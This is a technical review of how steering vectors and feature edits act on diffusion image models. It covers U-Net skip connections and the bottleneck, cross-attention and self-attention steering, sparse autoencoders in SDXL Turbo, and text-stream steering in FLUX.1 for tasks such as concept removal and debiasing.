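*Faster Diffusion* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead reuses the encoder's output, including all the skip features, and runs the decoder at every step. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder features changed little between neighbouring steps, with a mean squared change below 0.4, while that of the decoder features reached about 5. Part of this gap may reflect larger values in the decoder, since the measure doesn't correct for scale. Reusing encoder features gave pictures similar to the originals. When decoder features were reused instead, objects went missing,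 such as the glasses when the prompt was for a bearded man with glasses and a beanie.

The two methods seem to rest on conflicting assumptions about whether decoder features can be out of date. This is probably because DeepCache still recomputes the outer decoder layers at each step, which lets it correct the stored features. The survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) still describes the two as separate options for U-Nets.

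Neither group combined feature reuse with a steering vector, but the two-path analysis predicts the effects. With DeepCache, a vector added at a refresh step would stay in the stored features and act on every step until the next refresh. With Faster Diffusion, the edited image would not go back through the encoder until the next refresh, so the skip features would lag behind the edit. In Faster Diffusion's 50-step schedule, the last 14 steps all use old encoder features. A steering strength tuned on the ordinary sampler might therefore be wrong for either method.

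### Training with different skip connections

Rescaling or zeroing a path in a trained network gives the decoder inputs it was not trained on. Training a new network without that path avoids this problem, but the new network may learn to use the remaining path differently than the original did.

*U-Shape Mamba* (2025) removed the skip connections from a U-shaped network built from state-space layers, an alternative to attention. FID worsened from 16.87 to 22.84. The generated animal faces were less sharp but still looked good, which suggests that the main path can learn to carry everything except some of the detail.

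Skip connections help more when the network compresses the image more. *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026) added them to two transformers. FID barely changed in the one with constant width, from 3.59 to 3.63, but improved from 3.50 to 3.10 in the one that narrows towards the middle. Similarly, *U-REPA* (2025) attributes the U-Net's fast training mostly to its shrinking feature maps, with skip connections making up for the information lost.

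Skip connections also help the network reproduce its training images. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) deleted one or two connections at each resolution, and the models still memorised more than 90% of the time. The figure fell below 90% only when the paper deleted three connections at 32×32, the highest resolution tested.

Experiments on a transformer in *Let The Pixels Through* (Lei, Wu and Chu, 2026) suggest that skip connections matter for the image information they deliver, more than for giving the training signal a shorter route back to the early layers. Blocking gradients through the connections while still letting features through improved FID slightly, from 52.1 to 50.1. Connecting the network's input directly to every decoder layer, instead of pairing encoder and decoder layers, improved it to 47.8.

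Lei and colleagues argue that a fixed way of joining the paths is a poor fit for denoising, because the input is a reliable guide at low noise and a poor one at high noise. They let the backbone control how much of the skip signal enters each decoder layer:

$$\text{gated skip} = W_1\big(W_2\,g \odot \text{SiLU}(W_3\,u)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the backbone feature, $g$ is the skip feature, SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. Adding this gate lowered FID from 47.8 to 36.2.

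In an ordinary U-Net, a vector added at the bottleneck doesn't change the skip features until the next denoising step. With such a gate, a vector added to $u$ would change which parts of $g$ get through in the same step, so it could suppress details from the unedited picture that conflict with the edit.

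## Where can Stable Diffusion be steered?

Researchers have steered Stable Diffusion at the bottleneck, through the skip connections and at the attention layers. Copying bottleneck activations from one image's generation into another's barely changes the result, so the bottleneck affects the image less than it does in the face models that Asyrp edits. A vector trained for Stable Diffusion's bottleneck can still change the gender of the person shown, but in one direct comparison, editing the attention layers was much better at removing nudity than editing the bottleneck.

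### Swapping the skip connections

Schaerf and colleagues generated a picture A and stored its skip features and bottleneck activations at every step. They then generated a picture B from the same starting noise with a different prompt, and replaced some of B's features with A's. Their method, SkipInject, needs no training, and they tested it on Stable Diffusion 2. The effect depended on which features they copied:

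| Features copied from A into B | Effect on B |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck | "almost imperceptible" |
| Three skip connections at 8×8 | Small |
| Three skip connections at 16×16 | B takes A's layout but keeps its own colours and textures |
| Three skip connections at 32×32 | Random distortions |
| Three skip connections at 64×64 | Similar to blending the two pictures' pixels |

In one example, image A showed an elephant on a savannah and image B showed a zebra. Copying the 16×16 features produced an animal with the elephant's outline and the zebra's stripes, in A's landscape with B's colours.

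Copying two of the 16×16 connections, which the paper calls $l=4$ and $l=5$, is enough to set the whole layout. Copying $l=4$ alone transfers only the structure of the foreground, and copying $l=5$ alone hardly changes the picture. The paper's text counts the connections from the input, but a figure caption counts them from the bottleneck. The stated size of $l=4$, 1,280 channels at 16×16, fits only the count from the bottleneck, because counting from the input would put $l=4$ at 32×32.

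Users can also copy the features partially:

$$g' = g^B + \gamma\,(g^A - g^B)$$

This is activation addition at a skip connection, with the difference between two pictures' activations as the steering vector. A strength of $\gamma = 1$ gives the full swap, and larger values exaggerate it. Schaerf and colleagues found that over 90% of the 1,280 channels showed the same shape, either at different brightness levels or inverted, so copying only some of the channels also gives a weaker edit.

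#### When the swap matters

Copying the features has little effect during the first 150 of the 1,000 timesteps, and during the last 150 it only refines the picture. In between, the first half of denoising sets the foreground and the second half sets the background, so if the copying stops halfway, the picture has A's subject and B's background. Schaerf and colleagues saw this in every picture they generated, though they didn't measure it quantitatively.

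The skip features can change the foreground only in the early steps, which fits Tinaz and colleagues' finding that bottleneck edits could no longer move objects in the middle steps. They can still change the background late, which is more surprising because large regions should settle first. But the last step at which the skip features can change a region may not be when the model first settles it. A plain background may be easy to repaint long after it first appears.

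SkipInject also works on Stable Diffusion Turbo, a version trained to generate a picture in one step, but it gives less control over the background there. That fits the timing result, since a one-step sampler has no later steps in which to change the background separately.

#### How well SkipInject works

One benchmark asks each method to redraw a picture in a style named by a prompt. CLIP alignment measures the match with the prompt.

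| Method | CLIP alignment (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SkipInject, $l=4$ | 28.55 | 0.67 |
| SkipInject, $l=4$ and $l=5$ | 26.27 | 0.57 |
| Artist | 28.33 | 0.62 |
| CLIPStyler | 26.14 | 0.51 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 23.59 | 0.47 |

Copying only connection $l=4$ gave the best prompt match among the eleven entries in the full comparison. Artist, another training-free method, matched the prompt almost as well and changed the picture less. Copying both connections preserved more of the original, but CLIPStyler preserved even more with nearly the same prompt match. SkipInject is therefore competitive on this test, but not clearly better than the alternatives. On separate tests of general image editing, Schaerf and colleagues report that SkipInject achieved one of the best combinations of prompt match and preserved structure.

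### Does the bottleneck hold the content?

The findings on InjectFusion and SkipInject seem to conflict. InjectFusion mixes the bottleneck activations of two pictures, and an early version of its paper concluded that the bottleneck holds a picture's content and the skip connections convey its style. Schaerf and colleagues, who developed SkipInject, found the content in the 16×16 skip connections and the style in the decoder's main path.

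Different definitions of "content" explain little of this disagreement. Schaerf and colleagues use "content" to mean an object's structure, and "style" to mean its colours, textures and patterns. In the InjectFusion study, raters likewise said the jawline and nose came from the picture that supplied the bottleneck, and the skin colour from the other one. The structures do differ in scale. Aligned portraits all have roughly the same outline, so InjectFusion mostly changed features inside it, while SkipInject replaced the outline itself. But InjectFusion also moved the bed in pictures of bedrooms, so its bottleneck edits could affect layout too.

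The face models work on pixels, whereas Stable Diffusion works on a compressed code. In the 256×256 pixel model, the bottleneck holds a sixth as many numbers as the image, so the network has to compress its input. Stable Diffusion's bottleneck holds 1,280×8×8 = 81,920 numbers, five times as many as the 64×64×4 code it processes. That is enough to store the layout, so a lack of capacity can't explain the weak effect of the swap. However, a network that doesn't have to compress its input may not learn to rely on its bottleneck. Repeating the swap in a latent diffusion model trained only on faces would help test this.

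Stable Diffusion was also trained on far more varied pictures. When faces are aligned, a bottleneck location describes the same part of every face, but in pictures of an elephant and a zebra it can describe different parts. Copying mismatched features should then distort the picture, as it did when Jeong and colleagues swapped the bottlenecks of two faces. Swapping bottlenecks in Stable Diffusion did almost nothing. This suggests that the decoder relies little on the bottleneck, which varied training data alone wouldn't explain.

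The prompt is a better explanation. In a face model without prompts, information about who or what the picture shows has to come from the noisy image, and much of it seems to pass through the bottleneck. In Stable Diffusion, cross-attention layers in the decoder bring in the prompt again after the bottleneck. If the bottleneck encodes an elephant and the prompt is "zebra", these layers can restore the zebra, and classifier-free guidance amplifies the prompt's effect. The prompt specifies much less about where the animal's legs and back should be, so the decoder gets the layout from the 16×16 skip connections. One could test this by swapping the bottlenecks of two pictures generated with empty prompts.

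The two papers also used different sampling rules, but this can't be the whole explanation. Haas and colleagues used an ordinary symmetric update when they swapped the bottlenecks of two faces, and the swap still changed high-level features such as apparent gender.

### Vectors trained for the bottleneck

A swap can only insert an activation the model would produce for another image. A trained vector can be much longer than the change a swap makes, and its direction can be optimized for its effect on the output. In the toy decoder, for example, producing a full smile in one step takes a vector five times as long as that change. Consistent with this, Tinaz and colleagues moved objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by adding very strong vectors at the bottleneck.

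Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, trained such vectors without labels or captions from people. To find a "female" direction, they proceed as follows:

1. Generate about 1,000 pictures with a prompt that names the attribute, such as "a photo of a woman".
2. Add noise to one of the pictures at a random timestep.
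3. Ask the frozen model to predict the noise from a prompt without the attribute, "a photo of a person", while adding a vector $c$ at the bottleneck.
4. Adjust $c$ to reduce the error, and repeat for 10,000 steps.

The loss is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, but only $c$ can change:

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^+, t, y^-, c)\|^2$$

Here $x_t^+$ is the noisy picture of a woman, and $y^-$ is the prompt that doesn't mention gender. The vector $c$ lowers the error by supplying the missing gender information. At low noise levels, the picture already shows a woman, so training at higher noise levels probably shapes $c$ the most. The vector has 81,920 numbers, one for each number in the bottleneck, and the sampler adds the same vector at every step.

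#### Balancing gender and race

Li and colleagues tested the vectors on 36 professions, using prompts such as "a portrait of a doctor". For each picture, they chose the male or female vector at random. They measured the imbalance on a scale from 0 (an even mix) to 1 (everyone in the same group). The table compares their vectors with UCE, which edits the model's weights to correct particular professions.

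| Test | Unmodified model | UCE | Bottleneck vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gender, with "successful" in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Race, with "successful" in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The vectors came from prompts about a "person", so these results show that they also work for people described by their jobs. They worked poorly for some professions with strong stereotypes. The gender imbalance fell only from 1.00 to 0.80 for construction workers and from 0.92 to 0.72 for hairdressers. A score of 0.80 means that 90% of the people had the same gender, presumably male for construction workers. If every picture with the male vector showed a man, the female vector failed in about 80% of the pictures where it was used. The prompt may override the bottleneck in these cases, which would fit the explanation for SkipInject's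 weak bottleneck swap.

Several vectors can be used at once. Combining gender and age vectors left the average gender imbalance at 0.12, no worse than with gender vectors alone. A "running" vector trained on pictures of dogs also made the model draw cats and people running.

SkipInject shows that skip connections are important for layout in Stable Diffusion. Li and colleagues set them aside, assuming from experiments on models without prompts that they were less important for compact semantic information. Setting them aside matters less for an attribute such as gender, because changing it needn't move the person in the picture.

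#### Removing unwanted content

To suppress nudity, Li and colleagues trained an "anti-sexual" vector on pictures the model generated when instructed to avoid sexual content. On 931 prompts likely to produce such content, adding this vector reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 37% to 22%. Subtracting a trained "sexual" vector reduced it only to 30%. Subtracting a vector can therefore work less well than training and adding its opposite, perhaps because the vector was never subtracted during training.

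Together, the anti-sexual and anti-violence vectors reduced the share of images with unwanted content from 41% to 27% across all 4,703 prompts in the full test, which also covers harassment and other categories. Image quality on ordinary captions fell slightly, with FID rising from 14.1 to 16.0. Adding vectors for more categories removed more unwanted content but made the images worse and less faithful to the prompt.

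#### Borrowing features from retrieved pictures

*ImageRAGTurbo* tests a weaker kind of bottleneck edit in one-step Stable Diffusion Turbo. It finds a captioned picture similar to the prompt, runs it through the U-Net's encoder without noise, and blends the resulting bottleneck activation into the new picture's by spherical interpolation. With 80% of the weight on the new picture's own activation, the TIFA score rose from 0.779 to 0.781. TIFA measures how well a picture matches its prompt, using questions such as whether it contains a boat.

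Choosing the best of nine blending strengths for each prompt raised the TIFA score to 0.816, above the original 50-step model's 0.811. This overstates the benefit, because the strengths were chosen using the same score. A fairer comparison would be the best of nine ordinary pictures generated from different starting noises, which would also score higher than a single picture.

The full method replaces the fixed blend with a small trained network at the bottleneck and scores 0.801 without a search. Training also fine-tunes the U-Net's decoder, so the gain may not come entirely from the bottleneck. One-step generation also makes bottleneck edits harder, because no later step can carry the change into the skip features.

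### Steering cross-attention outputs

Cross-attention layers are an obvious place to change what a prompt contributes. In *CASteer*, Gaintseva, Ma and colleagues (2025) compute a separate steering vector for every cross-attention layer and denoising step. They generate images from pairs of prompts with and without a concept, such as "junco, baroque style" and "junco" (a bird). They average each layer's output over all image locations and pairs, then subtract the average without the concept from the average with it. To add the concept, they add a multiple of this vector to the layer's output at every location and rescale the result to the output's original length.

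Removing a concept requires more care, because a fixed vector might be too weak for one location and too strong for another. CASteer therefore measures how much of the concept each location's output $o$ contains and subtracts in proportion:

$$o' = o - \beta\,(v \cdot o)\,v$$

If $v$ has length 1, then $v \cdot o$ is the component of $o$ along the concept. Setting $\beta = 1$ removes this component, and $\beta = 2$, the value that Gaintseva and colleagues use, reverses it. A component of 3 becomes −3, and the length of $o$ stays the same. (The paper's formula divides the mean difference by its squared length, but $\beta = 2$ has the effect they describe only if $v$ has length 1.)

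The rule barely changes a location whose component is close to zero. As written, though, it also turns a component of −3 into 3, which adds the concept where the output pointed away from it. Subtracting only positive components would avoid this.

#### How much it removes

Gaintseva and colleagues tested the removal of nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on five sets of prompts, most of which try to get around safety measures by describing nudity indirectly. They steered every cross-attention layer with vectors from 216 prompt pairs, and compared the results with those of Li and colleagues' bottleneck method. The table gives the share of prompts that still produced nudity:

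| Prompt set | Unmodified model | Bottleneck vector | CASteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 27.0% | 5.7% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 93.3% | 15.9% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 69.6% | 2.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 90.7% | 58.1% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% | 69.7% | 14.8% |

The bottleneck vector barely helped, and on I2P it made the result worse. Li and colleagues had reported a large improvement on sexual prompts from the same collection, so differences in the detectors or settings probably affect the size of the gap. Cross-attention still did much better on four of the five sets. The bottleneck vector may be a weaker edit, since it changed the pictures less on ordinary captions, with an FID of 23.0 from the unmodified model's output, compared with 28.5 for CASteer.

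CASteer also removed particular characters and styles. When it used a vector to remove Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised that style in 25% of the pictures generated from prompts for it, down from 95%. For other artists' styles, the recognition rate fell from 95% to 90%. Removing the cartoon dog Snoopy reduced the CLIP score for Snoopy from 78.5 to 49.0, while Mickey Mouse's score fell only from 74.7 to 71.9.

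#### Which layers to steer

In SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, Gaintseva and colleagues tried steering only the first few cross-attention layers, only the last few, or one at a time. No single layer was enough, even at high strength. They suggest that the remaining layers kept supplying information from the original prompt, which also supports the explanation for the weak bottleneck swap. Steering nearly all the layers expressed the concept strongly but could change the layout or the person's identity. Steering the 36 decoder layers gave a good balance. The researchers judged these comparisons from example pictures.

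SDXL also has a distilled version, SDXL Turbo, which needs only one to four denoising steps. Gaintseva and colleagues computed vectors from a single Turbo step and used them at every step of the full model. In their examples, these vectors could smoothly change a cat into a giraffe. Using Turbo also saves a lot of computation, because preparing the vectors no longer requires a full sampling run for every prompt.

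### Finding the layers that choose an attribute

A prompt such as "a photo of a person" doesn't mention gender, so cross-attention can't supply it from the text. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* looks for the layers that determine attributes the prompt leaves open. Its method, ICM, generates about 3,000 images from general prompts, labels them with a separate classifier, and records the activations after each attention layer. It averages each activation over all image locations and trains a logistic regression to predict the label from these averages.

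Layers where this prediction is accurate are candidates for steering. The regression's weights also provide the vector. If $w$ is the weight vector at a given layer and timestep, the edit is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the predictions were more accurate after self-attention than after cross-attention, and accuracy peaked near the bottleneck. For gender, the method steers four self-attention layers, one in the bottleneck and three in the decoder's 16×16 block. The 16×16 block also receives the skip connections that SkipInject copies. The method uses a strength of 10. It starts steering after the first 15 steps because the predictions are unreliable before then and a later start preserves more of the layout.

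Steering the same blocks after cross-attention was much less effective. The table gives the distance from an even mix, where lower is better:

| Steering site | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| After cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| After self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

The paper proposes that self-attention combines scattered cues from the noise, such as long hair in one place and lipstick in another, into a consistent person. The steering results support this more strongly than the predictions do, because a layer can contain information that the decoder never uses. The fine-tuning results were less clear, since training the self-attention layers worked better for gender but training the cross-attention layers worked better for age and race.

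CASteer's success with cross-attention is compatible with these findings. CASteer mostly removes concepts that a prompt asks for, directly or indirectly, and it steers every layer or the whole decoder, while ICM uses only a few layers to change attributes that the prompt leaves open.

#### Is it better than the bottleneck?

The paper also compares ICM with four methods that steer the bottleneck. Among these, H-Distribution uses guidance from a classifier trained on bottleneck activations, and DiffLens uses features from a sparse autoencoder. Image similarity is the CLIP similarity between the steered and original images, averaged here over the three attributes.

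| Method | Gender | Age | Race | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | – |
| Asyrp | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 | 0.85 |
| H-Distribution | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 | 0.84 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 0.81 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 0.88 |
| ICM | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 0.89 |

A bottleneck method had the lowest error for every attribute. ICM improved all three attributes substantially, and it preserved the original pictures slightly better than DiffLens and much better than Li and colleagues' vectors. Self-attention can therefore be a better site for preserving the rest of the picture, but the bottleneck also works for these attributes. The scores for the other methods come from the DiffLens paper, so small differences may reflect the test conditions.

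Choosing the right layers matters more in SDXL, which has 70 self-attention layers. In one test, the prompt was "a photo of the USA president" and the vectors steered 100 pictures towards Barack Obama:

| Steered layers | Success | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the most accurate predictions | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Steering the chosen layers had most of the effect of steering all 70, with much less damage. Steering random layers left the pictures more similar to the originals, partly because it changed the president less often.

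### Sparse features in SDXL Turbo

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, whose U-Net has 11 transformer blocks, each with several self-attention and cross-attention layers. Surkov and colleagues removed the contribution of one block at a time and chose the four whose removal changed the pictures most. They then ran the model on 1.5 million captions, using one sampling step, and recorded what each of these four blocks added to its input. This gave one vector for each position in a 16×16 grid, or 384 million vectors per block.

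Each autoencoder describes a vector of 1,280 numbers as a sum of features from a list of 5,120. In the best version, at most 160 features are active at each location. A user can add a feature's vector $f$ in a chosen region:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \alpha\,M_{ij}\,f$$

Here $\Delta D_{ij}$ is the block's contribution at location $(i,j)$, and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. For example, a "tiger texture" feature can put stripes on a pirate's face without changing the background.

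The blocks had different roles:

| Block | Position in the U-Net | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Encoder | Composition, including the size and position of objects |
| mid.0 | Bottleneck | Subtle and hard to describe |
| up.0.0 | Decoder | Local details |
| up.0.1 | Decoder | Colour, texture and style |

Editing mid.0 had a weak effect, as did swapping the bottleneck in SkipInject, but the two tests aren't equivalent. Schaerf and colleagues replaced the whole bottleneck activation, while Surkov and colleagues changed only what one transformer block adds to it. Some features in mid.0 responded to recognisable things, such as people in the background or the left edge of the main object, but changing them had little visible effect, so a feature with a clear meaning isn't necessarily useful for steering.

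#### Do sparse features improve on plain steering?

To compare features with simpler edits, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise with slightly different prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny. A segmentation network marked the relevant regions. The researchers then found the features that differed most between the two pictures and transferred them from one to the other. The test contains 296 pairs in nine categories, including changes of object, pose, colour and background.

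They compared the features with individual neurons and with plain steering, which transfers the blocks' whole contributions inside the marked regions. At the same LPIPS distance from the original picture, sparse features matched the new prompt better in every category except deleting an object, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere. Plain steering was still "highly effective", and transferring more features brought the results closer to those of plain steering. The autoencoder's main advantage is that a user can transfer only part of a change.

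The features selected for colour, material, background and style came mostly from up.0.1, and those for the other categories came mostly from up.0.0. Few came from mid.0 or down.2.1, although down.2.1 had a strong effect on composition in other tests. Few may have come from down.2.1 because the paired pictures started from the same noise and had similar prompts, so their compositions already matched. The selection also ranks features by how much their activity differs between the pictures, not by their effect on the output.

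#### From one step to many

The autoencoders were trained only on single-step generation, but they also reconstructed activations well in the four-step version of Turbo and in the full SDXL model. The set of active features settled early in sampling and then changed little from one step to the next. In Surkov and colleagues' examples, editing all the steps changed the picture most, and starting later preserved more of the original. Features from down.2.1 became effective earlier in sampling than those from up.0.1, so composition again came before style.

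SDXL normally uses classifier-free guidance, which Turbo doesn't. Adding the tiger feature to both the prompted and the unprompted run produced no visible stripes, even at twice the usual strength. Adding it only to the prompted run worked, and also subtracting it from the unprompted run worked best. Surkov and colleagues say that the two additions inhibit each other, but the guidance formula already predicts a large difference in strength. If the feature shifts the noise estimate by $\delta$ in each run, adding it to the prompted run and subtracting it from the unprompted one shifts the guided estimate by

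$$w\,\delta + (1-w)(-\delta) = (2w-1)\,\delta,$$

which is $14\,\delta$ at a guidance scale of 7.5. Doubling the feature's strength in both runs gives only $2\,\delta$.

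## What changes in diffusion transformers?

A diffusion transformer denoises an image over many steps, as a U-Net does, but it has no bottleneck, and a plain one has no skip connections to carry unedited features past the edit. Comparing the two helps separate the problems caused by the U-Net's shape from those caused by repeated denoising. Steering vectors also work in transformers, and in the tests so far they had most of their effect in the early steps. Users still have to choose the vector's strength and which locations receive it.

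*Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion transformers as a dominant family of modern generators, which includes Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's video model Sora.

### The same width at every layer

William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced the U-Net with a plain transformer in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), and their best model outperformed earlier U-Net diffusion models on ImageNet. The transformer cuts the compressed image code into small square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. Every block then adds an update to every token, without changing the number of tokens or their length:

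$$H^{\ell+1} = H^{\ell} + B_\ell(H^{\ell})$$

$H^{\ell}$ stands for all the tokens entering block $\ell$, and $B_\ell$ for the update. The running total is called the residual stream. It is usually much larger than the network's input:

| Network | Numbers in the input | Numbers in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel U-Net for 256×256 faces | 196,608 | 32,768 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 (U-Net) | 16,384 | 81,920 |
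| U-ViT-L/2 (transformer) | 4,096 | 263,168 |

If an edit adds $v$ after block $\ell$, the stream at the end of the network is $H^{\ell+1} + v$ plus the updates from all the later blocks. Those blocks take the edited stream as input, so their updates change too. The original content stays in the stream, so a weak vector may have little effect. But every later block receives that content with the vector added, whereas a U-Net's decoder also receives unedited content through skip connections.

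### Transformers with long skip connections

Some transformers keep the U-Net's skip connections. *All are Worth Words* (Bao, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduced U-ViT, which treats the image patches, the timestep and any prompt as tokens of equal width. Long skip connections link the first half of its blocks to the second half, and a network with 21 blocks has ten of them.

Bao and colleagues found that adding the early features to the later ones didn't help. The residual stream is a sum that already includes the early features, so adding them again only increases their weight. Joining the two sets of features and mixing them with a learned matrix worked best. They concluded that long skip connections are crucial, while shrinking and enlarging the image is not always necessary.

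Later experiments make the first conclusion doubtful. Long skip connections made almost no difference to the constant-width transformer in *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion*. *Simpler Diffusion (SiD2)* (2024) replaced the skip connections between individual blocks with a single one for each change of resolution. This made small models slightly worse, but larger ones did as well or better.

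Some diffusion transformers still use long skip connections. The text-to-image model in *i1* (2026) has them by default from its first 14 layers, and no other layer range tested was consistently better. Lei and colleagues connect the network's input directly to the decoder layers. Whether unedited features can bypass an edit therefore depends on the transformer.

### Editing U-ViT at its input

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Editing in Transformer-Based Flow Matching*, looked for an equivalent of h-space in a U-ViT trained on celebrity faces. They first tried editing the middle layer, but this often produced poor pictures or changes unrelated to the original image. Edits at the start of the network, before the image code is divided into patches, worked much better. They call the 4×32×32 space at this point u-space.

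Strictly speaking, this changes the network's input instead of a hidden activation. The directions are mean differences between real images, computed separately for each timestep. They could add a smile, make a face younger or change its apparent gender, and they could be combined. Principal components were less useful in u-space because the same component changed different attributes in different pictures.

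Hu and colleagues attribute the middle layer's failure to the lack of spatial compression. The middle layer also has 64 times as many numbers as u-space, which they say made the averaged directions unstable. The long skip connections could also explain the failure, because an edit in the middle leaves all the skip features unchanged for that step, whereas an edit at the input changes them. Repeating the test in a transformer without long skip connections would help decide between these explanations. Later work has steered the inner layers of such transformers, so constant width alone doesn't prevent steering.

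#### Timing and step size

The edits still depended on timing. With 100 sampling steps, adding the vector during the first 5 or 10 had too little effect, and adding it throughout lost the original picture. Adding it during the first 30 to 50 steps worked best. Adding it at evenly spaced steps across the run worked poorly, even at every second step, which uses as many additions as the first 50 steps. Hu and colleagues judged these tests from example pictures.

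Their model uses flow matching, as do Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter transformer from Black Forest Labs. Flow matching mixes image and noise in a straight line:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image code. The network predicts the velocity $\epsilon - z_0$, and a sampling step of size $\Delta$ subtracts $\Delta$ times this prediction from $z_t$. If a vector shifts every predicted velocity by $\delta$ between $t = 1$ and $t = 0.5$, it shifts $z_t$ by $-0.5\,\delta$ in total, whether the sampler takes 5 steps or 50. If we ignore how the network responds to its changed input, the strength therefore doesn't need rescaling when the number of steps changes, and the same is true of a symmetric edit in DDIM.

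Some samplers choose their own step sizes, so they need directions at timesteps where nobody has measured them. Hu and colleagues interpolate between the two nearest measured directions. This worked well with a fine grid of measurements, but a grid of only ten timesteps caused large errors.

### Steering the text tokens in FLUX.1

The first 19 blocks of FLUX.1 keep text and image tokens in separate residual streams. The streams exchange information through joint attention, in which every token takes a weighted average over all text and image tokens. *SHIFT* adds steering vectors to the text stream after each of these blocks, mainly to suppress unwanted content. It also shifts a single summary vector of the prompt, which the network uses separately from the text tokens.

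The vectors are mean differences between activations for paired prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". *SHIFT* used 20 pairs for an object and 135 for nudity. Each of the 512 text-token positions has its own vector of 3,072 numbers. After adding the vector, the method rescales each token's activation to its original length.

#### A bypass inside each block

A vector can miss part of a concept even without long skip connections. Suppose the text tokens entering a block are $X^-$ without the concept and $X^+$ with it, and the block's updates are $R^-$ and $R^+$. A steering vector measured from the updates alone gives

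$$X^- + R^- + (R^+ - R^-) = X^- + R^+,$$

but the output with the concept is $X^+ + R^+$. The edit misses the difference $X^+ - X^-$, which goes around the block through the residual stream. Measuring the vector from the block's full output includes this difference. For a single pair of prompts the match is exact, and for an average over many pairs it is approximate.

In a test on nudity, steering the full output also worked better than steering the attention layer's output inside the block. It left 85 detections instead of 97, and FID on ordinary captions was 32.3 instead of 34.5.

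#### What the edits removed

The main version of the method also adjusts the steering strength to the prompt and the current activations. Prompts unrelated to the concept get little or no steering, and an upper limit prevents excessive steering on closely related ones. Without this limit, steering away from nudity sometimes removed the whole person from the image.

On 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures, this version reduced nudity detections in the four-step FLUX.1-schnell from 612 to 105. The best competing method, which retrains part of the model, reduced them to 342. FID on ordinary captions rose only from 31.6 to 31.9. About two thirds of the original detections were of body parts such as bellies, feet and buttocks. Detections of exposed breasts and genitals fell from 200 to 34.

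Vectors from FLUX.1-schnell also worked in FLUX.1-dev, a version that uses 28 steps. They reduced detections from 605 to 156, compared with 152 for vectors computed from FLUX.1-dev itself.

#### Why one vector works for every step

An abstract of *SHIFT* for the ICML 2026 conference describes adding vectors at "selected layers and timesteps". In the full paper, the standard method instead steers all 19 blocks at every step, using the vectors from the first. The table shows what happened when the experiment restricted the steps or blocks while removing Snoopy from FLUX.1-schnell's pictures:

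| Text-stream steering | CLIP similarity to "Snoopy" (×100, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No steering of any kind | 28.0 |
| None, but prompt summary shifted | 26.5 |
| Last two steps | 26.5 |
| First two steps | 18.8 |
| All four steps | 18.7 |
| All four steps, separate vectors for each | 18.7 |
| All four steps, blocks 0 to 6 only | 21.7 |
| All four steps, blocks 12 to 18 only | 26.2 |

The success of a single vector is better explained by the late vectors having little effect than by stability over time, the interpretation in *SHIFT*. The measured directions change between steps. In the worst case, the cosine similarity between a block's directions at the first and second steps was only 0.26, and similarity was lowest at the last two steps. Steering the text tokens in the last two steps gave the same score as shifting only the prompt summary. In an analysis the paper cites, Mazur, Konovalova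 and Alanov attribute about 90% of the computation to text-stream features at the first step and only 5% at the last.

### Reinforcement learning as a constant vector

Developers often use reinforcement learning to make a trained generator score higher on a reward, such as a model of human preferences. This changes the weights, so it can change the activations differently for every prompt and token. Meral and colleagues tested how much of the improvement remains if the activations change in the same way for all prompts and tokens.

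Their vectors for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium differ only between blocks, streams, prompted and unprompted runs, and the early and late halves of sampling. This makes 288,768 numbers in total, about 1.5% as many as in the learned weight changes they were trying to reproduce. The fitting compared predicted velocities, without using the reward:

$$\|v_{\text{steered}}(z_t,t,c) - v_{\text{RL}}(z_t,t,c)\|^2$$

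Simply averaging the activation changes gave much worse vectors. The table shows the share of each reward gain that the two kinds of vector recovered.

| Model and reward | Mean difference | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD 3.5, human preference, no penalty for drifting from the original model | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD 3.5, legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
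| SD 3.5, correct objects and composition | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev, human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |

Mean differences can be a poor test of whether steering is possible. For legible text, nearly all the gain came from the component of the fitted vectors orthogonal to the mean difference.

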